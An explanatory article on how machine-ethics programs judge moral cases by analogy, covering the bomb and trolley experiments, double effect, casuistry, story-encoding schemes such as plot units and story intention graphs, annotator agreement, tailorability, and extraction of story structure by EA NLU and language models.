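# Judging moral cases by comparing stories: how computer systems represent narratives and reason from stored examples

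## What it means to judge a case by comparing it with others

Case-based moral reasoning means judging a new situation by comparing it with situations whose moral verdict is already settled. People do this all the time, often without stating any principle, as when a parent tells a child that hiding the broken vase was just like last week's lie about homework. Since the 1990s, researchers have built computer programs that approach moral questions in a similar way, using story-comparison techniques that date from the early 1980s. In the simplest design, a program stores descriptions of situations with their verdicts, looks for one that resembles the new situation, and proposes the same verdict. This work belongs to machine ethics, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with building moral judgement into machines.

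Most of the difficulty lies in the word "resembles", as two stories about a bomb make plain.

### The two bomb cases

A bomb in a restaurant is about to kill nine guests. In the patio case, somebody can throw the bomb onto the patio, where it will kill one guest. In the thrown-guest case, somebody can throw one guest onto the bomb, which will kill that guest. In both cases, one guest dies if somebody acts and nine die if nobody does.

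In *Throwing a Bomb on a Person*, Waldmann and Dieterich (2007) asked students at the University of Göttingen to rate whether the person in each of these stories should act, from 1 ("definitely not") to 6 ("definitely yes"). Each student saw only one version; 25 rated the patio case and 29 the thrown-guest case. On average they favoured throwing the bomb and opposed throwing the guest. Three other pairs of stories, about a runaway train, a hospital virus and a torpedo, produced the same reversal, and the overall difference was large (1.71 standard deviations).

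The psychologists kept the versions apart because, in pilot work, people who read both noticed how alike they were and carried their judgement of one over to the other. Comparing two cases can therefore erase a distinction that people draw when they read each case alone.

A program that compares stories by surface similarity, meaning likeness in characters, objects, setting or wording, will do the same. Both stories have a restaurant, a bomb, nine guests in danger, one victim and an act of throwing. Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, point out that each bomb case is the other's closest surface match, so a person who knows one is most likely to think of it when they meet the other. Copying the verdict across then gives the wrong answer, meaning one that conflicts with what most participants said. Blass and Forbus openly use this majority standard because they are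 modeling how people judge, not trying to prove what is right.

The two stories differ in how their events connect. In the patio case, the nine survive because the bomb is no longer near them, and they would survive even if the patio were empty. In the thrown-guest case, they survive because a human body lies on the bomb, so the rescue would fail without the victim.

### The parts of a comparison

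One of the train stories from the same experiment is a better comparison for the patio case. A high-speed train is about to hit a bus with ten passengers, and a railway employee can divert it to a side track, where it will hit a bus with two. This story shares almost no words with the restaurant story, yet participants favoured acting in both.

Suppose a program has stored the train story with its verdict and now receives the patio case. Each described situation is a case, and the stored cases form the case library. The train story is the base, the case the program reasons from, and the patio case is the target, the case it reasons about. To compare them, the program needs each story as a relational structure, which describes entities and the relations between them, including relations between relations. "The employee diverts the train" relates two entities, while "Diverting the train causes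 the ten to survive" relates one event to another. The comparison in the bomb pair depends on relations of this second kind.

A mapping is a set of correspondences between the parts of two cases. Here the train corresponds to the bomb, the employee to the person in the restaurant, the ten passengers to the nine guests, and the two passengers to the one guest on the patio. The stored case also says that the employee should divert the train, a statement with no counterpart yet in the new case. Replacing its parts with the corresponding parts of the new case gives a candidate inference, that the person should throw the bomb. This is only a suggestion, because a mapping can match the parts of two cases well and still support a false conclusion. The mapping works because events, causes and motives are connected in similar ways in both cases, which is called structural similarity.

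A program can store the train story whole, as a single case or exemplar. It can also merge the story with similar ones into a generalisation, which keeps what they share. A generalisation from the train and patio stories would roughly describe someone turning a danger away from a larger group and towards a smaller one, and would omit the bus and the restaurant.

### Protected values and double effect

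Two ideas from psychology and philosophy help explain why people judge the bomb cases as they do, and both recur in the programs built to reproduce those judgements. The first is the protected value, or sacred value, which people refuse to trade off whatever the consequences. The usual example is "It is wrong to kill a person." Blass and Forbus describe this value as attaching to the act of killing, not to the resulting death, so saving nine lives does not automatically make it permissible to end one.

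By itself this would rule out both throws, since the person who throws the bomb onto the patio also kills someone. The doctrine of double effect distinguishes the two cases by holding that causing harm can be permissible as a side effect of preventing a greater harm, even where causing the same harm as a means would not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence and sets out a traditional version with four conditions: the act must be good or at least indifferent in itself; the agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one; the bad effect must not be the means to the good one; and there must be a serious enough reason to accept the harm. The patio case plausibly meets all four, while the thrown-guest case fails the third. In a close parallel that the encyclopedia reports from the philosopher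 Shelly Kagan, someone shoves a soldier onto a grenade to protect the others, and we would say that the shover intended the harm to the soldier as a means.

Double effect may still be the wrong explanation of the students' judgments. Waldmann and Dieterich tested it in a second experiment, in which 123 students each rated one of three versions of the train story. With an ordinary side track, the average rating for diverting the train was 4.85. In another version, the side track looped back to the main line, so the train would have gone on to hit the ten if the bus with two passengers had not stopped it. Those two passengers were now a means of saving the ten, yet the average rating was almost the same, at 4.74. It fell to 3.73 only when the employee had to push the smaller bus into the train's path. This evidence suggests that the ratings depended on whether the action redirected the threat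 or moved the victims. Waldmann and Dieterich suggest that people attend to whatever the action moves and give less weight to everyone else, a tendency they call "intervention myopia".

Hauser, Young and Cushman, however, had found that a looped track lowered approval somewhat. Waldmann and Dieterich attributed this to the wording of that study, which likened the victim to a heavy object. Their own results also differed between groups of students. The second group rated even the pushed bus slightly above the midpoint of the scale, while the first had rated it below the midpoint. A verdict that looks settled in a case library may therefore depend on which students were asked and how they were asked.

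Both explanations fit the bomb pair, because the guest thrown onto the bomb is both a means and the thing moved. Blass and Forbus, who took their eight test stories from Waldmann and Dieterich's first experiment, chose double effect as the simplest account of those results while acknowledging the criticism. A program's success on such stories therefore cannot show which distinction people use. Research by Joshua Knobe, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also found that people are more likely to call an outcome intentional when they disapprove of it. If so, whoever labels a death "means" or "side effect" in a stored case may already have made a moral judgment about it.

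### Rules, sums and examples

Most programs in machine ethics do not work from cases. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field and distinguishes systems by what guides them, such as explicit rules, the consequences of actions, or collections of judged examples.

Adding up consequences is the easiest method to picture. In Jeremy, a 2005 program whose name recalls the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, the user enters how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring to each person affected, and how likely that is. The program then recommends the action with the greatest net pleasure. In both bomb cases, a method of this kind counts nine lives against one and recommends the throw, with no way to record how the one death comes about.

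The right rules can do better. The rule "never kill" forbids both throws. Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which some researchers have programmed into real robots, prohibits both harming people and letting them come to harm through inaction, so in either restaurant every option breaks it. A rule that contains the doctrine of double effect separates the cases, and Zhong and colleagues list several attempts to write that doctrine in formal logic. They consider such systems transparent because one can trace each conclusion back to its premises. They also note that people have to encode all the relevant information by hand, and that the resulting systems work poorly in messy real situations.

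In reasoning from cases, the builder supplies judged examples and need not state the principle behind them. This is attractive when people agree about the examples but disagree about the principle. The builder must still do some work by hand, though. If the description of the thrown-guest case omits the fact that the victim's body shields the others, comparison cannot supply it. Many systems therefore use a few rules to fill in a description before comparing it with others.

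### Casuistry

People judged moral cases by comparing them long before computers existed. Casuistry, the ethical tradition of reasoning from settled cases, flourished among Catholic thinkers, especially Jesuits, between about 1550 and 1650, and has a counterpart in Talmudic reasoning. Its name became an insult after Blaise Pascal attacked the Jesuits in the 1650s for using clever distinctions to excuse wealthy sinners. The casuist starts from a paradigm case, one everybody agrees on, and asks how far the new case resembles it. In Albert Jonsen's *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics*, the similarities and differences between the two determine the judgement. Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin led a revival of the method in the 1980s. Toulmin had practical grounds for this, having served on a US national commission on research with human subjects. Its members agreed fairly easily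 on hard cases while disagreeing thoroughly about moral theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics*.

Casuistry's weak point is the choice between rival comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* gives the example of a surrogate motherhood contract, which might be more like hiring a babysitter, which is clearly acceptable, or more like paying a prostitute, which is not so clearly acceptable. Each comparison picks out a real feature of the contract. According to the entry, little useful can be said in general about how to decide between them. Courts manage somewhat better because they treat earlier decisions as precedents, or reasons to decide later cases the same way, though a judge can always argue that the new case differs in a way that matters.

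Comparing a single pair of cases can also lead people to generalize too far. James Rachels imagined one man who drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance and another who merely watches his cousin drown. Both men seem equally wicked, and Rachels concluded that the distinction between killing and letting die does not matter morally. Kagan named the error in this kind of argument the "additive fallacy", because a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases may make a great deal of difference in another. The looped track case illustrates the same problem, since whether someone was used as a means seemed to distinguish the bomb cases but hardly mattered on the railway. Philosophers still dispute whether avoiding such errors ultimately requires general principles.

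### From a story to a verdict

A computer system that works this way has to solve a series of problems:

1. It needs a way to represent a story, with the events, actors, causes and motives on which a moral judgement may depend.
2. It has to extract those parts from ordinary text, unless a person writes them in by hand.
3. It matches the new case with a stored one and finds the mapping between them.
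4. It draws a verdict from the match, which means deciding what to do when two good matches disagree.
5. With a larger library, it must first carry out retrieval, selecting the few cases worth comparing closely. A program with eight stored cases can simply try them all.
6. Its builders then test the result, and find out whether a correct verdict came from the relevant relation or from some accident of wording.

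An early mistake travels. A program that stores the bomb cases without their causal links can match them flawlessly and still confuse them.

### A short timeline

Researchers did not take up these problems in one continuous effort. Much of the early work had nothing to do with morality.

- 1982: Winston (1982), in *Learning New Principles from Precedents and Exercises*, continues work at MIT on reasoning from one story to another. His memo *Learning and Reasoning by Analogy* describes a program that answers questions about *Hamlet* from knowledge of *Macbeth*.
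- 1983: Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, proposes that analogy follows rules that depend on the form of a description and not on its subject matter. A program based on the theory, the Structure Mapping Engine, follows in 1989.
- 1994: MAC/FAC, a program for retrieving similar cases from a large memory, appears in the same year as Truth-Teller, which compares dilemmas about whether to tell the truth.
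- 2003: SIROCCO retrieves past cases and professional codes that bear on a problem in engineering ethics. McLaren (2006), in *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, presents it and Truth-Teller as programs that implement aspects of casuistry.
- 2008: MoralDM applies the Structure Mapping Engine to moral dilemmas, alongside explicit rules.
- 2015: Blass and Forbus extend MoralDM with retrieval and with generalisations built from several cases.
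- 2020s: Researchers train and test language models, neural networks that learn to predict text, on large collections of judged situations. Some then supply the models with decided cases to reason from.

In 2025 Zhong and colleagues called case-based reasoning "noticeably outdated" within machine ethics. They attribute its decline to machine learning, which also works from examples but can handle far more of them. Blass and Forbus worked with eight stories, and the research behind SIROCCO drew on the decisions of an engineering board that had published about 400 of them. By comparison, SCRUPLES, a collection that researchers have used to study the moral judgements of language models, contains about 32,000 real-life situations described in ordinary prose.

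## Writing a story down as events, actors, causes and motives

A program can compare two stories only by comparing descriptions of them, so someone first has to decide what a description should contain. Fables are popular for this work because they are short and their morals depend on who did what, and why. One old scheme, Vladimir Propp's 1928 list of recurring plot steps in Russian folktales, did poorly in a 2026 test with language models. The schemes described here start from events, feelings or motives.

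In Aesop's fable of the wolf and the crane, a wolf with a bone stuck in his throat promises a crane a reward if she removes it. She puts her head into his mouth and pulls the bone out. When she asks for the reward, the wolf says that getting her head out of his mouth unharmed was her reward. A moral judgement of the story probably depends on the facts that the wolf broke a promise and that the crane took a risk that benefited somebody else. Some ways of writing the story down leave out at least one of these facts.

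### Logical statements

The most direct method writes each event as a predicate, the word for what happens, followed by its arguments, the entities that take part. Elson and McKeown, in *Building a Bank of Semantically Encoded Narratives*, encode the fable of the fox and the crow this way. The fox flatters the crow until she sings, and the cheese falls from her beak. The sentence in which he stands beneath her and calls her a noble bird becomes two statements:

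```
standUnder(fox1, tree1)
say(fox1, crow1, noble(crow1))
```

The name `fox1` refers to a particular fox, so every later use of the name means the same animal. The second statement contains another, because what the fox says is itself a claim about the crow.

The wolf and the crane might look like this in the same style:

```
e1  stuckIn(bone1, throat(wolf1))
e2  promise(wolf1, crane1, if e4 then e6)
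e3  putInto(crane1, head(crane1), mouth(wolf1))
e4  remove(crane1, bone1)
e5  request(crane1, wolf1, e6)
e6  give(wolf1, reward1, crane1)     (never happens)
e7  refuse(wolf1, e5)
    cause(e1, e2)
    cause(e2, e4)
    enable(e3, e4)
```

The last three lines relate one event to another, which is the kind of relation that separated the bomb cases. The promise is explicit and ties payment to the removal of the bone. The bone was removed, but the wolf did not pay. A program still needs a general rule to conclude that the wolf broke his promise, because without one `promise` is only a label that two stories may share. The rule is roughly that someone who promises to do something on a condition, and refuses once the condition is met, has broken a promise.

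The risk is harder to encode. Nothing in these lines indicates that putting one's head into a wolf's mouth is dangerous; readers infer that themselves. An encoder can add that the wolf could have bitten the crane, and the wolf's closing joke gives good grounds for doing so. The encoder would then have to decide whether the crane realised this at the time, which matters for judging how brave she was. All these additions are optional in the notation.

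Even minor rewording can change a story's moral content. Elson and McKeown ask annotators, the people who encode the stories, to put passive sentences into the active voice to make encodings more consistent. "The Crow was hugely flattered by this" becomes "The fox flattered the crow". Elson and McKeown note that the first sentence is about what the crow believes, while the second reads as though the fox set out to flatter her and succeeded. They therefore have annotators encode the new statement as a belief, so that the crow believed the fox had flattered her. An annotator who forgets this step turns a statement about an effect into one about an intention, and the doctrine of double effect depends on that distinction.

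### Plot units

Wendy Lehnert's *Plot Units and Narrative Summarization* (1981) takes almost the opposite approach. It leaves out most of what happens and records how events affect the characters. Each character has a column of states, marked + for an event that is good for them, − for one that is bad, and M for a neutral mental state, such as wanting something. Links within a column show that one state motivates, ends or is equivalent to another, or that a mental state leads to an outcome. Other links connect the columns of different characters.

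The smallest linked groups have names. A bad event that motivates a mental state is a "problem". A mental state that leads to a good event is a "success", and one that leads to a bad event is a "failure". Larger patterns, such as retaliation, combine several of these pieces. A short encoding of the fable needs only six states:

| Moment | Wolf | Crane |
|---|---|---|
| The bone sticks | − (in pain) | |
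| The wolf offers a reward | M (wants the bone out) | M (wants the reward) |
| The crane removes the bone | + (relieved) | |
| The wolf refuses to pay | + (keeps the reward) | − (goes unpaid) |

The wolf's column contains a problem and then a success, and the crane's contains a failure. A link across the bottom row connects his gain with her loss. The symbols stay the same if a householder replaces the wolf and a plumber replaces the crane, which is an advantage for a program that is supposed to ignore surface similarity.

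The abstraction loses a good deal of detail, though. A crane who merely hoped for a reward would produce the same symbols as one who was promised it, because the words in brackets are not part of the pattern. An encoder could give the wolf another M for his promise to pay, but a plan to cheat the crane would also be an M. Her risk is left out entirely, because her head comes out safely and her column has no symbol for a harm that could have happened but did not.

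### Story intention graphs

A later scheme keeps the detailed events and adds the motives. *DramaBank* (Elson, 2012) describes the story intention graph, a set of relations that covers goals, plans, intentions, outcomes, feelings and time. The collection of stories encoded in this way, also called DramaBank, runs from short fables to epic poetry and contemporary nonfiction.

One part of the graph is a timeline of logical statements like those above, each linked to the passage of text it came from. A second part, the interpretive layer, holds the goals, plans and beliefs that explain why the characters act. Links between the two parts show, for example, that an action is an attempt to achieve a goal, or that it fulfils one. The graph also records whether an outcome is good or bad for a character.

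*PersonaBank* (Lukin, Bowden and colleagues, 2017) applied the scheme to personal stories from blogs. In one of them, a squirrel comes to drink from a dog's water bowl, is frightened by its own reflection and falls off the deck. The graph represents approaching the bowl as an attempt to achieve the squirrel's goal of drinking, which would be good for its health. The fright works against that goal, and the fall ends the goal and damages the squirrel's health.

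The main links for the wolf and the crane would be these:

| Event on the timeline | Link | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| The bone sticks | damages | the wolf's health |
| The wolf promises a reward | attempts to cause | the wolf's goal that the crane remove the bone |
| The crane removes the bone | fulfils | the wolf's goal |
| The crane removes the bone | attempts to cause | the crane's goal of having the reward |
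| The wolf refuses to pay | ends | the crane's goal |

The interpretive layer would also contain the crane's belief that removing the bone would cause the wolf to pay her. This belief captures her reliance on his word, which the plot units lost. It also distinguishes her from a crane who helps out of pity, whose goal would be the wolf's recovery. Encoders can record the danger as another belief, that the wolf might bite her if she puts her head into his mouth. The annotation software lets them place imagined events on a separate timeline, so that readers don't mistake the bite for something that happened.

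The wolf's intentions are harder to encode, because it is unclear from the fable whether he ever meant to pay. If he didn't, the promise was a lie he had planned from the start. If he changed his mind once the bone was out, he broke a sincere promise. Many people would judge the two differently, and the encoder has to choose one or leave the intention blank. Elson and McKeown had the same difficulty with the fox. They note that the fable gets its moral point from the crow being undone by vanity and the fox planning all along to exploit it, neither of which is stated in the text. The morally important part of a graph may therefore be the part with the least support in the text.

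Obligation is also awkward to represent. An annotator can mark an action on the timeline as something a character is obliged to do, but the interpretive links are about what characters want, plan and believe. The wolf's refusal ends the crane's goal of getting a reward. If the crow had refused to give the fox her cheese, the links would show her ending his goal in the same way, even though only the wolf owed anything.

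### Narrative chains and schemas

Nathanael Chambers and Dan Jurafsky, in *Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Event Chains* (2008), were after something more general than a record of one story. A narrative chain is a partly ordered set of events that share a protagonist. Each event consists of a verb and the grammatical role that the protagonist has with it. The crane's part in the fable would look like this:

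```
remove (subject)  →  request (subject)  →  refuse (object)
```

A program builds such chains from large amounts of news text by counting how often two verbs share a participant. The following year, the two researchers introduced narrative schemas, which join the chains of several participants and record what kind of character usually fills each role. A schema for a prosecution might include police who arrest a suspect, a prosecutor who charges the suspect and a court that convicts the suspect.

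A program might learn a schema in which one party hires another, the second does the work and the first pays. The wolf's refusal to pay would then stand out as a departure from the schema, which is a useful hint that something has gone wrong. But what usually happens can differ from what somebody owes. If newspapers wrote about employers mainly when they withheld wages, refusal might become the typical last step. Chains also contain no goals or beliefs, so they omit the risk and the crane's reliance on the promise. Their great advantage is that nobody has to encode the stories by hand.

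### What encoding costs and how far people agree

Hand encoding is slow, even with good software. Elson and McKeown's annotation tool, Scheherazade, offers menus of predicates and arguments drawn from two electronic dictionaries, WordNet and VerbNet, which supply more than 92,000 kinds of object, 27,000 kinds of action and 14,000 kinds of condition. As the annotator works, the tool turns the encoding back into plain English so that the annotator can check it against the original. The results are stilted but usually clear. In one fable, a lion talks a bull into removing his horns, and a retelling ends with "The lion ate the bull because the bull was hornless."

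The first trial of this version of the tool, by Elson and McKeown (2009), in *Extending and Evaluating a Platform for Story Understanding*, used nine annotators with about 20 minutes of training. They produced 17 encodings of four fables. To compare two encodings, a program paired up the statements that seemed to express the same idea and scored each pair from 0 to 1. For statements *a* and *b*, the score is

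s(a, b) = ½ × [ 1 / (1 + h) + the average similarity of their arguments ]

where *h* is the average number of steps from the two predicates up the dictionary's tree of meanings to their nearest common ancestor. Identical predicates have an *h* of 0, so the first term is 1. Predicates with no common ancestor score 0 on that term.

The researchers then converted the scores for whole stories into kappa, a measure where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. They estimated chance agreement by comparing randomly generated stories. Average kappa for the four fables ranged from 0.19 to 0.33, which is low.

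Some of this disagreement is trivial. One annotator wrote that the lion was asleep, as a condition, and another that he was sleeping, as an action. The dictionary has no common ancestor for the two, so the pair cannot score above one half, however well the rest matches. Other differences may be real. Where one annotator wrote that the lion "flatters" the bull, another listed the individual compliments. Elson and McKeown could not tell whether the second annotator disagreed that it was flattery or just preferred more detail. This matters a lot for a moral comparison, since a list of compliments contains no hint of manipulation. When asked what the tool handled badly, annotators most often mentioned abstract nouns, such as "kindness".

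Agreement was better in the 2010 experiment. With several hours of guidance, two undergraduates each encoded the same 20 fables and reached a kappa of 0.51, usually called moderate. The researchers had also changed how they measured word similarity, so the longer training may not account for all the improvement. More importantly, the experiment covered only what the fables state, not the interpretive layer. Elson and McKeown tried that layer separately on five fables, with experts in literary theory, and found that different annotators identified "disjoint but similar motivations". That is encouraging for literary analysis, but a moral verdict can depend on exactly which motive a character had.

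After some practice, the undergraduates took 30 to 45 minutes to encode a fable of 80 to 175 words. At that rate, one person would need 16,000 to 24,000 hours, or about eight to twelve years of full-time work, to encode the roughly 32,000 situations in SCRUPLES. The encodings would still not include unstated motives.

PersonaBank contains 108 everyday personal stories averaging 269 words, 55 of them positive in tone and 53 negative. Only 21 have an interpretive layer. Expert annotators encoded each story once, and Lukin and colleagues chose not to measure agreement because a story has so many possible interpretations. They also reported that Elson had found agreement very difficult to measure even for fables. They mainly wanted software that retells stories in different styles, which requires only one rich and coherent encoding of each story. Agreement matters more in a case library, because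 two reasonable encodings of a story may lead to different verdicts.

The stories in the corpus are also easier to encode than those in ordinary life. Its builders picked stories that they thought they could encode, and they encouraged annotators to skip remarks that did not advance the plot. In one skipped passage, a restaurant employee complains that the company "really messed up my training" and then adds, "It was one person really." These remarks are not events in the story, but they are about who was to blame, and it would be hard to compare cases morally without that information.

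### Finding analogies between encoded fables

In a companion paper, *Detecting Story Analogies from Annotations of Time, Action and Agency* (2012), Elson tested whether the interpretive layer helps to identify similar stories. His program compared encoded fables by the relations among their goals, actions and outcomes. It predicted people's ratings of how similar or analogous the fables were better than a measure that compared only the statements about events.

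The two fables above show why. Their events have little in common, since the crow sings and drops some cheese while the crane pulls out a bone. In the interpretive layer, though, both stories have a speaker who tries to talk a bird into doing something, a bird who does it for her own reasons, and an outcome that fulfils the speaker's goal but not the bird's. Elson and McKeown had argued earlier that many of the interesting connections between stories lie in goals, plans and conflicts, and Elson's result supports this.

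The result gives more limited support for moral reasoning. The measure used for comparison is a weak baseline, since it lowers the score when one story says "asleep" and the other says "sleeping". All the stories were fables, and the raters judged how alike they were, not right and wrong. The stories of the fox and the wolf are a good analogy by this standard, but the fox never promised the crow anything. A program that took the wolf's story as its base and the fox's as its target could produce the false candidate inference that the fox broke his word.

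People also disagree about which stories are analogous and how. Nagarajah, Ilievski and Pujara (2022), in *Understanding Narratives through Dimensions of Analogy*, labelled 44 pairs of Aesop's fables for six kinds of likeness, including similar relationships between characters, similar events, matching causal links and compatible morals. Three annotators judged the same three pairs to check the labels. They agreed completely about shared physical attributes, but their agreement on relationships, events and morals was mostly close to chance. Three pairs are far too few for a reliable figure, since changing a single answer can greatly change the agreement score (kappa). Nagarajah and colleagues explain the disagreement by noting that annotators often based an analogy on attributes or events that the fable only implied. If the annotators had kept to what the fables state, they would have found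 very few analogies.

### Tailorability

The person encoding a story has to add things that the text does not state. This can introduce error, because they can shape the description, perhaps without noticing, so that the program gives the result they expect. Researchers on analogy call the extent to which a description can be shaped in this way its tailorability.

Suppose a researcher wants to show that a program can use the fable of the wolf and the crane to judge a new case, in which a man promises his neighbour money for help moving house and then does not pay. The researcher writes `exploit(wolf1, crane1)` in one encoding and `exploit(man1, neighbour1)` in the other. The program matches the two and classes the man's act as wrong. The researcher had already made the moral judgement by choosing the word "exploit", so the result does not show that the program can reason morally by analogy.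 Including the causal links that two stories share and omitting those that only one of them has can have the same effect, and is harder to notice.

David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter made a similar objection to the whole field in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992), with the Structure Mapping Engine as a main target. In their view, much of the difficulty of analogy lies in seeing a situation in the right terms. If people do that part by hand and give the program two neat structures that already correspond, only the easy part is left, which is finding the correspondence. The program's defenders replied that researchers can study comparing descriptions separately from constructing them. That is a fair reply for a theory of comparison, but it is less helpful for working out whether a complete system can judge a case that nobody has prepared for it.

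An encoder can bias a story without trying to prove anything. In a PersonaBank story about a protest at a G20 summit, the blogger writes only that the protesters have different views on how to run the government. The interpretive layer gives them the goal of not being ruled by the government. That is one possible reading, but a program that compared the encoding with stories of revolution would find a closer match than the blog post justifies. The choice of dictionary entry can also add a judgement. WordNet has one entry for "fox" as an animal and another for a shifty, deceptive person, and Scheherazade displays the difference so that annotators do not pick the second by accident.

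A fixed vocabulary still offers some protection because it stops encoders from inventing a predicate to suit the result they want. Guidelines also help. Elson and McKeown allow a causal link only where the text mentions one, or where one event is the sole or joint reason for another. Nagarajah and colleagues required annotators to support each claimed analogy with explicit statements, such as that the lion is friends with the ass, which lets others check the basis for the analogy.

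Who does the encoding probably matters more. Elson and McKeown's nine annotators had to make the retold story as close as possible to the original, a goal unrelated to any later comparison. A moral test could go further and use encoders who do not know the expected verdict or which stories the program will compare. Two people could also encode each case independently. If swapping their encodings changes the program's verdict, the verdict depends on the encoder. Because the stated and interpretive layers are separate, testers could also run the comparison with and without the encoder's additions to see whether the result changes.

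These precautions multiply the work of encoding stories by hand, which was already considerable. The alternative is to have a program produce the structure from the text, which removes the encoder's discretion over individual cases. But the program's builder can still adjust it, or simplify the wording of the stories, until the program produces the right relations.

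## Extracting the structure from ordinary text

MoralDM, the 2008 program that judges moral dilemmas partly by analogy, works from logical statements and cannot read a story in English. Its builders at Northwestern University used a separate system, EA NLU (Explanation Agent Natural Language Understanding), to produce the statements. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008), in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, present this partly as an answer to tailorability. Experimenters have less freedom to tailor a description because several projects share EA NLU and its terms come from an existing knowledge base. The group published both the text and the resulting statements for one dilemma, the famine convoy, so readers can see how much freedom remained.

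The dilemma comes from a 1999 psychology study by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron. A convoy is carrying food to a refugee camp in Africa during a famine, and you learn that another camp has more refugees. Redirecting the convoy would save 1000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die.

### Rewriting the story

A person first has to rewrite the story, because EA NLU's grammar covers only a limited range of simple sentences. *A Pragmatic Approach to Computational Narrative Understanding* (Tomai, 2009) prints the original and rewritten stories side by side. The convoy story becomes four sentences. The first describes the convoy and the famine, and the second reads "1000 people in a second refugee camp will die." The other two describe saving them by giving the order and the 100 deaths it would cause.

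The rewriting changes the story's content as well as its grammar. The original only implies the 1000 deaths, by saying that you can save people. The rewritten story states outright that these people will die, and EA NLU later uses that statement to infer that doing nothing is an option. The rewritten story also omits the remark that airplanes cannot be used, which ruled out one way of feeding both camps. Tomai explains that the group left out several details that did not affect the choice as MoralDM represented it. Keeping them would have made the test harder, since deciding which details matter is part of judging a case.

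### Parsing and word meanings

The program then parses each sentence, which means working out its grammatical structure. The first sentence has two possible structures because "in Africa" could describe either the famine or the transporting.

EA NLU gets the meanings of words from ResearchCyc, Cycorp's very large collection of facts about everyday objects, people and events. A word brings up one or more frames, which are templates for a kind of thing or event with slots for the participants. Tomai and Forbus (2009) give the example of "save", which can mean rescuing someone, keeping something or saving a computer file. The rescue frame has slots for the rescuer and the beneficiary. The grammar of "you can save them" makes "you" the rescuer and "them" the beneficiary.

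In the MoralDM experiments, a person picked the right frame from a menu whenever there was more than one. The first sentence of the convoy story required five of these choices, including whether "trucks" meant vehicles or truck drivers. The program worked out by itself only what pronouns and similar expressions referred to. Choosing from a menu still leaves less room for tailoring than writing statements freely, because the menu includes an option like `exploit` only if the word is in the story.

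### Possible futures and the choice between them

Most of what matters in the convoy story has not happened yet. EA NLU therefore sorts its statements into discourse representation structures, which work like nested boxes. Each box holds the things under discussion and what is true of them, and a label on the box shows whether its contents are actual, expected or merely possible. In simplified notation, the story looks like this:

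```
ACTUAL     convoy1 is transporting food1 to camp1
WILL BE    [ die1: 1000 people in camp2 die ]
POSSIBLE   [ order1: you order convoy1 to [ go to camp2 ]
             order1 causes save1: you save the 1000 people ]
POSSIBLE   [ order1 causes [ die2: 100 people in camp1 die ] ]
```

Without the boxes, the same 1000 people would both die and survive in the representation. The content of the order has its own box because a convoy that is ordered to go somewhere may not go.

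Nothing so far mentions a choice. MoralDM therefore sends EA NLU a query for an event of choosing, the options, and what each option causes. EA NLU tries to prove these facts from the story and some general rules. Two inferences do most of the work. If something bad is going to happen and "you" could intervene, then not intervening is also an option. And if you can save people, there must be something to save them from, for which the 1000 expected deaths are the obvious candidate. The result, with shorter names than in the original, is:

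```
(isa selecting1 SelectingSomething)
(choices selecting1 order1)
(choices selecting1 inaction1)
(causes-PropSit (chosenItem selecting1 inaction1) die1)
(causes-PropSit (chosenItem selecting1 order1) save1)
```

Other statements record that the rescue prevents `die1` and that the order causes the 100 deaths. Across the eight scenarios Tomai reports, the finished description contained an average of 66 statements, 50 taken from the sentences and 16 inferred. MoralDM's rules used 46 of them to reach a decision.

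The published description of the convoy also appears to contain a mistake. *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making* (Dehghani, 2009) lists all the statements in the description, and they place the 100 deaths in the camp that receives the food. The mistake did not affect MoralDM's verdict, which is to do nothing, because the main rules behind it depend on who dies and how many, not where. It might affect a comparison with another case, because both groups of victims would appear to be in the same place.

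### How much people still did

The convoy story was one of the easier ones. In an experiment with all 12 of Ritov and Baron's scenarios, Dehghani and his colleagues encoded eight by hand because EA NLU could not translate them.

Tomai and Forbus later automated the choice of meanings using a form of abduction, or reasoning backwards from a conclusion to assumptions that would support it. The program looked for a combination of word meanings and sentence structures from which it could prove the facts that MoralDM needed. It succeeded in all four scenarios they tried, although people had rewritten the stories beforehand. The scenarios had about 63,000 to 694 million possible combinations, and the program needed about 6,000 to 105,000 assumptions. The method also particularly suits psychology experiments, because every story in them contains a choice. In an ordinary story, a program that selects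 meanings so as to find a choice might find one that isn't there.

People still had to supply some facts years later. When Blass and Forbus reused EA NLU's versions of the train and bomb stories in 2015, they edited them slightly by hand, adding facts such as that the passengers die when a bus is hit. Any reader would assume this, but the program would otherwise represent the collision without any deaths.

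### Extraction with language models

A language model can work from the original story, so nobody has to rewrite it. The usual method is to put the story in a prompt with a schema, a fixed list of fields for the model to fill in. A schema for moral comparison would need fields for events, the roles of the participants, causes, goals and intentions. If `e3` is the order to the convoy, the entry for the 100 deaths might be:

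```
{ "id": "e5",
  "event": "die",
  "roles": { "victims": "100 people in the first camp" },
  "caused_by": "e3",
  "foreseen_by": "you",
  "intended_by": null,
  "evidence": "100 people in the first camp will die",
  "status": "stated" }
```

The labels have to be consistent across stories, or "die" in one will not match "perish" in another. *CreativeInstruct* (2026), a study of creative writing by language models, handles this in two passes. The model first reads all the stories and makes a single vocabulary of actions, then encodes each story using only that vocabulary. The prompt forbids invented events and allows a causal link only where the text states or strongly implies it. This method would be awkward for a growing case library, because a new story with an unfamiliar action would mean changing the vocabulary and running the extraction again.

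Software can check part of the output. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, required the model to copy the exact words that describe each event, so a text search can expose an invented quotation. Formatting errors can also make answers unusable. Shahriar (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had five models fill in large tables showing how each event in a story relates in time to every other. One extra symbol could make a whole row unreadable, and reading the tables with a program that tolerated more formatting errors raised the share of usable answers from 60% to 84%. Shahriar also found that the logical consistency of a model's answers poorly predicted their agreement with the human annotations.

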